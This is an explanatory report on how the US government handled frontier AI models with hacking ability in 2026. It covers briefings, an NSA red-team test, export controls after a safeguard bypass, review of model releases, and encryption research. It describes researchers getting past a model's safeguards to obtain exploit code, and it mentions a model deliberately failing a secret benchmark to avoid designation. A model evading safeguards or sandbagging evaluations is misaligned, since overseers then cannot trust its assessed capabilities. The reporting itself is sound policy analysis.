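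In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, as ARY News reported. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. But the new version's successes on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, make a real improvement more likely.

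### Which agencies could use the model

An agency could learn from a briefing that Mythos had found serious flaws, but it needed the model itself to learn which of those flaws were in its own systems. In April, responsibility for defence did not determine who had access to the model.

CISA would normally pass such warnings on to water, power and transport companies. Later that month, Axios reported, citing two sources, that Anthropic had briefed CISA but that the agency did not have access to the model. CAISI was reportedly testing the model at the time. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not establish whether this turmoil explained the agency's lack of access.

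The NSA was already using Mythos, although the agency belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April attributes this to two sources, one of whom said the model was also being used more widely in the department. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that the NSA was looking for flaws in Microsoft products. Such work helps with both attack and defence. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that a flaw found in an adversary's network may also exist in American infrastructure. Officials would then have to weigh whether to exploit the flaw or repair it.

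| Body | In April 2026 | By early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Briefed by Anthropic, no access | Using Mythos to examine government code |
| CAISI | Briefed, and reportedly testing the model | No reported change |
| NSA | Using the model | Some parts had lost access to a newer version |
| UK AISI | Testing the model | Had lost access in June |

Some agencies wanted access that the White House had not yet approved. When agencies asked, the government's budget office said it was looking into the matter. Platformer reported that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. The concern had some basis, because Bloomberg had reported, according to TheWrap, that unauthorised users got into Mythos through an outside vendor.

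*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure. Its sources for this are several current officials and two other people, all anonymous.

Anthropic continued to hold briefings after the public announcement. A month later, on 7 and 8 May, it met the chief information officers of federal agencies to discuss defending their systems, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*.

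CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, about nine weeks after the public launch. On 11 June, Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, described access as still under discussion. The following week, a US official said that the agency had received the model about a week earlier but had no clear instructions from Cairncross's office, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

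By 8 July a CISA team was using Mythos to examine government code and had found numerous flaws, according to two sources in a Reuters report relayed by Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026). Neither source gave their number or severity. If the same flaws existed in April, the briefing did not reveal them.

The NSA had help that a briefing can't provide. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos to its needs, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. Even so, parts of the agency lost access to the successor model, Mythos 5, in late June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

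Private companies had made the first choices about who could defend themselves. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the episode's most striking feature was this reliance on a few private actors who don't answer to the public. Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it. A release would have helped small organisations that Anthropic hadn't chosen, but attackers would have received the model on the same day.

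### OpenAI's event for practitioners

Most of the roughly 50 guests at OpenAI's event in Washington on 21 April oversaw everyday security work at federal departments and national security agencies, according to Axios. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told them that the company hoped to help departments choose their most important uses for GPT-5.4-Cyber and to set up channels for sharing information about threats.

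People who do security work every day can judge a tool better than a cabinet secretary, because they know what a real flaw looks like, how many false alarms their staff can handle and how long a repair takes. Bessent and Vance could call in the heads of the banks or start work on an executive order, which security workers usually can't do, but they depended on other people to tell them whether Anthropic's claims were true.

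The timing also differed, because GPT-5.4-Cyber was already available to vetted customers and the guests gained no time to prepare before its release. The event could help them decide whether to apply for access, so it was closer to a product demonstration than a warning. OpenAI's briefings for the Five Eyes governments similarly aimed to get them vetted and signed up, and the company was working on access for state governments.

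OpenAI could sell its model and improve security at the same time. Chris Lehane said OpenAI's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. This addressed a gap in Anthropic's first rollout, which seemed to include few companies that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic added organisations in power, water and health care in June.

### Classified sessions for House staff

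On 23 April, two days after OpenAI's event, both companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Anews, relaying Axios, described these as among the first congressional briefings on the cyber threats from the new models. An aide said the discussions concentrated on critical infrastructure and also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". What either company claimed is not public because the sessions were classified.

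The same week, committee members saw a more vivid briefing, on models whose safeguards had been removed. It showed how such a model could assist with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called the demonstrations "very scary", and committee members said that the briefing had made regulation seem more urgent. It showed why safeguards matter, but gave members little evidence on whether the newest models were much more capable than older ones. Anthropic briefed members on Mythos in mid-May, about three weeks after it briefed their staff.

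### How a security test became a break-in

US intelligence agencies and Anthropic also tested Mythos on some of the government's most sensitive computer systems. This was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Public accounts of the result changed considerably as people repeated them.

| Date | Who gave the account | What they said |
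|---|---|---|
| Before or on 11 June | General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command, to Senator Mark Warner | The exact words are not public |
| 11 June | Warner, at a Senate hearing | The tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours" |
| About 20 June | Social media users | The NSA had confirmed a breach |
| 22 June | Tom's Hardware | The test covered the NSA's classified systems and took place on 11 June |
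| 23 June | An anonymous US official | Mythos identified certain flaws within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time |

The official gave AP a narrower account, which differs greatly from Warner's. Finding a flaw means locating a mistake that might let an attacker in. The attacker must then exploit it and get past any other defences. A tool that finds many flaws in an afternoon might still need days to break into one system, or might never succeed.

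The distortion grew in small steps. The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but its writer, Shashank Joshi, later said he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Tom's Hardware turned these tools and conditions into "other defensive tools" in a simulated environment, and Warner's "our classified systems" into the NSA's. It also gave the date of Warner's speech as the date of the test, then used that date to link the test to the government's 12 June order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. There is no other evidence for that link.

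Both main accounts have weaknesses. Warner spoke under his own name but was repeating a conversation, and he was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, which a dramatic result would support. AP's source was anonymous, and the government had an obvious interest in making its secret systems sound secure. The official also didn't say that Mythos had failed to get in, only that finding flaws within hours doesn't prove it got in within hours. AP's version is still more reliable because it separates finding flaws from getting in, which Warner's verb combined. A post on the forum Hacker News quotes a later update in which another official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, but a copied forum post is weak evidence.

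Some later reports kept the distinction. Constantin (2026) made clear in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that nobody had broken in from outside, and Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) printed Warner's words alongside the official's correction. The NSA has not published its findings, so readers can't check either statement. Members of Congress who heard only the speech would have got a much more alarming view of the model than AP's source gave.

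### Whether the warnings were marketing

The administration official who complained about "friendly ears" also accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, the technology policy analyst Pranesh Prakash argued that Anthropic was repeating a false claim OpenAI made in 2019, when it at first called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. Prakash argued that India should rely on open models instead.

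Computer security experts were often unimpressed, though they did not call the claims false. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", and said many of his colleagues saw Mythos as roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK National Cyber Security Centre, thought it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Both spoke to Scientific American for *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Clark himself said Mythos was ahead of others but not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026).

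Anthropic warns so often that each new warning is less informative, because listeners can't easily tell which ones matter. In 2026, 5 of every 1,000 words in the company's public statements concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on a podcast that whenever Anthropic frightens people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic. In this case he judged the danger to be "more on the real side", Newsmax reported. He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code will also get better at finding mistakes in it, and then at combining several mistakes into an attack. His opinion carries extra weight because he had spent the previous year dismissing such fears as a strategy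 for capturing regulators, so he gained nothing by agreeing with Anthropic.

The British tests are stronger evidence than anyone's opinion, and they support the claim that Mythos was a clear step beyond earlier models on tasks that Anthropic didn't choose. They don't confirm Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws in real software, which depends on developers' repairs and the partners' counts. The tests also weaken Prakash's comparison with GPT-2, because no government institute existed in 2019 to check OpenAI's claims.

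The limited release is weaker evidence of sincerity. Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the company may have given up little by withholding it. Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay.

The warnings may still have hurt Anthropic. Critics told the Financial Times that the company's talk of danger had helped to bring about the June order on foreign access, which led it to shut off its newest models for all customers. In a letter asking the government to withdraw the order, more than 100 security specialists described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The specialists had a reason to play down the danger, as Anthropic had to stress it, but their description is close to what Clark had said in April.

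## From previews to government review of releases, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their strongest cyber models before outside partners or customers could use them. Within a month, and before this voluntary process existed, the Commerce Department issued a binding order that led Anthropic to take two models offline, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a launch.

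### The June order, step by step

The review process is in section 3 of the order, which the White House published on its website. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design it with the White House and the Commerce Department. It has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide what result makes a model a covered frontier model.
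2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

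The last clause of the section rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. AP and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), both described the review as coming before public release. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, so under the order the government could have had that model as early as February. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered two days would also comply with the text.

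The choice of the NSA director matters because the agency works mostly in secret. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects designation to run as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking a civilian regulator would use. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for answering a developer, and officials will share their assessments only "as appropriate". A developer would therefore struggle to challenge a designation.

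The order is also limited to cyber ability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens would fall outside the process unless it was good at hacking too.

Crowell & Moring considers this the most far-reaching federal step into the AI market, going beyond Biden's 2023 order. Trump is requesting more than Biden did, since Biden required test results but not access to the models. But companies can legally ignore Trump's invitation, whereas Biden's order was compulsory for developers of the largest models.

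In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA still lacked full access to Mythos Preview on the day he signed the order.

### How the drafts changed

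Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but abruptly pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring. Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in roughly two months, so a 90-day review could have outlasted a model's time as the company's best.

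Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the order came weeks late because officials fought over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be. It isn't clear whether the clause against licensing was in the text from the start or was added to settle that fight.

### What ties the order to the spring briefings

There is good evidence that Mythos prompted the order. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to trigger panic and reported that the White House was weighing an executive order. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House began discussing what became the order with companies shortly after Anthropic unveiled the model in April.

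In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. Ten weeks before publication was 21 April, four days after Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent at the White House. Anthropic says it worked with several offices, including the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and the order gives all four a role in the review. Nobody involved in the Strawberry demonstration has made a comparable public statement.

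It is harder to attribute officials' actions to the private briefings in particular, because by May Anthropic had announced the model, the British institute had published its tests and, according to Axios, GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. Officials would have had reason to act even if Anthropic had told them nothing in March. The early warnings probably gave them a head start of a few weeks, but that is an inference from the order of events.

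### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later, the company received a government letter about both.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

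The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called this the first known American use of these powers in this way. The June order's clause against licensing didn't prevent this because, as Wilson Sonsini points out, the clause doesn't mention export controls.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code.

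If those results are right, the government restricted Fable 5 over something people could already do with older models. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, and the government has given no comparable account of its evidence. Officials may also have worried more about what else the same trick could unlock than about these particular flaws, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model.

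Fable 5 was recalled even though it had also undergone the kind of testing that the June order encourages. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

The directive also created problems for American defenders. Defense One (2026) attributed the NSA's trouble accessing Mythos 5 to the export controls. AP reported that the security specialists who asked the administration to withdraw the directive argued that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason".

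The dispute ended in stages:

- Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.
- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. In a letter seen by Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).
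- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quoted Anthropic's announcement, and GovConWire relayed Lutnick's own statement about Fable 5.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

Access to Mythos 5 was restored less fully. On 9 July only a narrow group of American organisations could use it, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners. After the 18-day legal ban ended, officials kept some say over who could use the stronger model.

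On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. The timing suggests a bargain, although no public document makes these promises a condition of ending the controls.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios cited a source familiar with the matter as saying that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, and the White House had been able to preview what the model could do. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

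OpenAI confirmed the outline the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The company wrote that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for the government, and that it was starting with a limited release at the government's request. The link between the preview and the official response is therefore much better documented than in the Strawberry case, where only the timing connects them.

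The accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote publicly of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent officials a list. Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Altman's public objection fits the memo better. He posted that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). Quartz reported that about 20 partners got access.

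A source told Gold that officials and OpenAI both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published results are broadly consistent with this. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, so the government intervened at a lower level of danger than the one OpenAI treats as most serious.

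CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The wider release began on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one, as Altman had hoped.

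| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A binding export control directive | A request |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 partners |
| How long the limits lasted | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |

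OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But when the request became public, its main rival had lost its two best models to a government directive and had not yet fully regained them. That example must have made refusal look risky, even though Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive.

The episode also gave companies a reason to play down their models' cyber skills in front of the officials who control releases. Strawberry's developers had little reason to fear that an impressive demonstration would delay their product. After June 2026, a company that showed officials a model with abilities like those of Mythos could expect a review and a shorter customer list.

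### Reports of wider control in July

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Its report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026) made the same claim a day later in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

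A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. The official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the CNBC story.

The headlines were stronger than some of the details. According to the Greek summary, the new arrangement "could" give the White House a decisive role in choosing early users, and Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes might then need official approval of their partners. This is a plan for future models. The June order already included joint selection of partners, so the new element would be a government veto over a company's choices. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 release, unless "approve" means only formal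 legal permission.

### The August framework

The White House announced in August that it had finished the testing framework on time but didn't publish it. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials to discuss the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Neither side announced an agreement.

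Even companies that had been briefed didn't know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Defense One (2026) found that an NSA official's public remarks that month did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had begun submitting models through it.

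Companies had some influence on the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model by giving them to different users, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. Officials may have had no objection in the first place, but private requests are rarely documented even this well.

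The framework leaves out open-weight models for a practical reason: nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But that also makes testing before release more valuable. This omission will matter more if open models catch up with closed ones in hacking, as Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in April. Campus Technology adds that companies using both kinds can't treat a government review of one as a measure of their overall risk.

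During the same weeks, OpenAI delayed Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "critical" cyber threshold, which GPT-5.6 had not reached. The company slowed work on the model, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, so the first known pause at that level followed company policy and not a government decision.

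### The Accord and the task force

In the autumn, the White House put more of the responsibility on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has four layers:

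- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by a model to get into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order and applies throughout a model's life. But company staff, directors and auditors do the checking, and the NSA and CAISI have no set role. Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from June. The Accord didn't cancel the June order, however, so a new cyber model could go through both processes.

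According to the text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering doing so. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may cause them legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development.

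On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. VandeHei believes that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the lead role, since he oversees the agency. This is a reasonable guess, but VandeHei cites nobody involved in the choice.

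The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the Accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls, according to Reuters. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The board review is the weakest commitment, because a company that tries to hold it by the deadline and fails has still done what it promised. None of the milestones requires a company to show a model to the government.

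### The report of rejected models

On 6 December, VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and added: "The administration has rejected or pulled back several models."

That sentence is the only public evidence for the claim. VandeHei cites no source for it, even an anonymous one, and doesn't identify a model, company or date. The rest of the article draws on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco, and reports that the administration had asked laboratories to pause work related to encryption.

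The words could also describe events already public. The government had pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and limited GPT-5.6, and those three models would be enough to count as "several". "Rejected" suggests something more, perhaps that officials told a company not to release a finished model. That would contradict the White House's statement in July that companies make their own decisions, and the June order gives officials no power to block a release. They would have needed export controls, some other legal authority or a request that the company felt unable to refuse.

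An outsider has no good way to choose between these readings. A developer that agreed to drop a model would probably not want to publicize it, and the June order provides for nondisclosure terms that could also bind the government. One named model, or confirmation from a company, would make the claim much stronger.

### Is it licensing?

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes critics' best-known phrase, "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", which came from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Ball used it in the spring, after the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos Preview and before Trump signed the June order. He was describing something narrower than the whole system people now apply it to.

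Strictly speaking, a licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act. The United States had no licensing of AI models in this sense in 2026, because no law required a developer to get permission for a release. The Fable 5 directive was binding but came after the model was on sale, and the GPT-5.6 limits, which came before launch, were only a request. Ball's description still fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch in practice, since OpenAI waited for officials to approve a wider release and, by Altman's account, each early customer.

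Shakeel Hashim of Transformer explained why a company might comply without a legal duty. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the spring request, but it would have risked worsening a bad relationship with the government. Campus Technology lists other pressures, including federal contracts, research funding and export controls. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary" for such reasons.

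Some critics think the government is controlling too much. David Sacks wrote that the country was departing "at our peril" from Trump's earlier strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Axios, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market". One argument for their view is that customers who can't get an American model may turn to a Chinese one that is nearly as good.

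Others accept government control but want rules for it. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, thinks a government is right to recall a dangerous model. But he objected to how the government handled Fable 5, calling the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic took much the same position while complying with the directive. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process that is set out in law and has a technical basis.

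*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress had made a similar complaint, attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, had asked senior officials how they decide that a model is a national security risk, which agency decides, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They wanted a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

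The case for the administration is that the models are dangerous and arriving quickly. A source defending the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that it reflected the model's "Mythos-like" abilities, not a general turn towards heavier regulation. The source said the administration only wanted to be sure that companies releasing such models had adequate safeguards. Hashim agreed that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets such abilities, but he thought improvised requests were a very poor solution. VandeHei saw "smart, proactive thinking" in the encryption talks. Altman also accepted part of the argument in July, saying that the developer of a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims if it wants broad access.

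The Commerce Department had the advantage of speed. It acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, which Congress could not have done. But acting fast also makes it easier to act on weak evidence. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, a few days of testing other models would have shown that Fable 5 added little to what attackers could already do. The government took 18 days to lift the controls, and during that time defenders lost access to the model too.

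Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the procedure. Someone who knew the benchmark's exact contents could use it to measure and improve a model meant for attacks, or train a model to fail on purpose and escape designation. Neither risk applies to publishing who decides, how long the decision may take, what reasons a developer will receive and how the developer can appeal. Officials could publish these rules and still order an immediate halt in an emergency, with written reasons to follow.

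## The private disclosures on encryption, summer to December 2026

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on sale or about to be when the government reviewed them. From the summer of 2026, officials also heard about research that no company planned to sell, in which unreleased models were making progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The public learned of these talks only in the first days of December.

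### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. A customer's computer and a bank's computer have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening to everything they exchange. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse.

RSA, a system from the 1970s, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. Working out that 53 × 61 = 3,233 is quicker than starting from 3,233 and finding the two primes. In the common 2,048-bit version, the product has 617 digits, and Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that breaking it would take many trillions of years. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same job with shorter keys. It is easy to add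 a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, but hard to recover that number from the result.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts have failed to produce a fast way to solve them. The best published attack on 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption needs about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers. The first row of the table shows how long that attack would take on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, and the other rows show what hypothetical better methods would change.

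| Steps needed | Time on one such machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2⁹⁶ | About 2,500 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | About 18 seconds |

A hundred machines would cut 2,500 years only to 25, whereas the method in the next row needs two weeks on a single machine. Finding such a method mostly takes mathematical reasoning. A mathematical shortcut is also harder to fix than a flaw in a program. The maker of a faulty program can send out an update, but a shortcut works against every product that uses the same algorithm, so all their makers would have to replace that algorithm.

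Governments already had a reason to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet, could break both quickly. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers think even a quantum computer couldn't solve in a reasonable time. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching (Parekh, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, 2026).

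Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are repeating grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on graph paper. If the grid has hundreds of dimensions and the attacker has only an awkward description of it, nobody knows a fast way to find that point. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard either, so a model that is good at mathematics might also weaken the replacements.

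### What the companies told the government

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. Other companies may also have spoken to officials.

The companies had not cracked the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That belief is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power they meant. Anyone could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption given trillions of years on the machine in the table, so the statement is alarming only if the companies meant an amount that they or a government could actually assemble. VandeHei doesn't give the amount, but he reports that the news spooked the NSA, so officials probably thought the amount was attainable.

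OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months", and that they had promptly told the US government. They didn't mention Google, CAISI or any request to stop. Nothing public shows whether officials watched a model at work, read a proof or only heard a summary, so these contacts could fit any of several kinds of briefing.

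The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused its cryptography research. On 3 December, The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt such research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 6 December, Reuters cited two people on how the companies had responded. Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google had brought its work almost to a standstill in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had stopped.

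These outlets seem to have done their own reporting, which makes the request more credible than a single story that others repeat, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. But in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) only restates VandeHei's article and acknowledges that The Next Web had not verified it.

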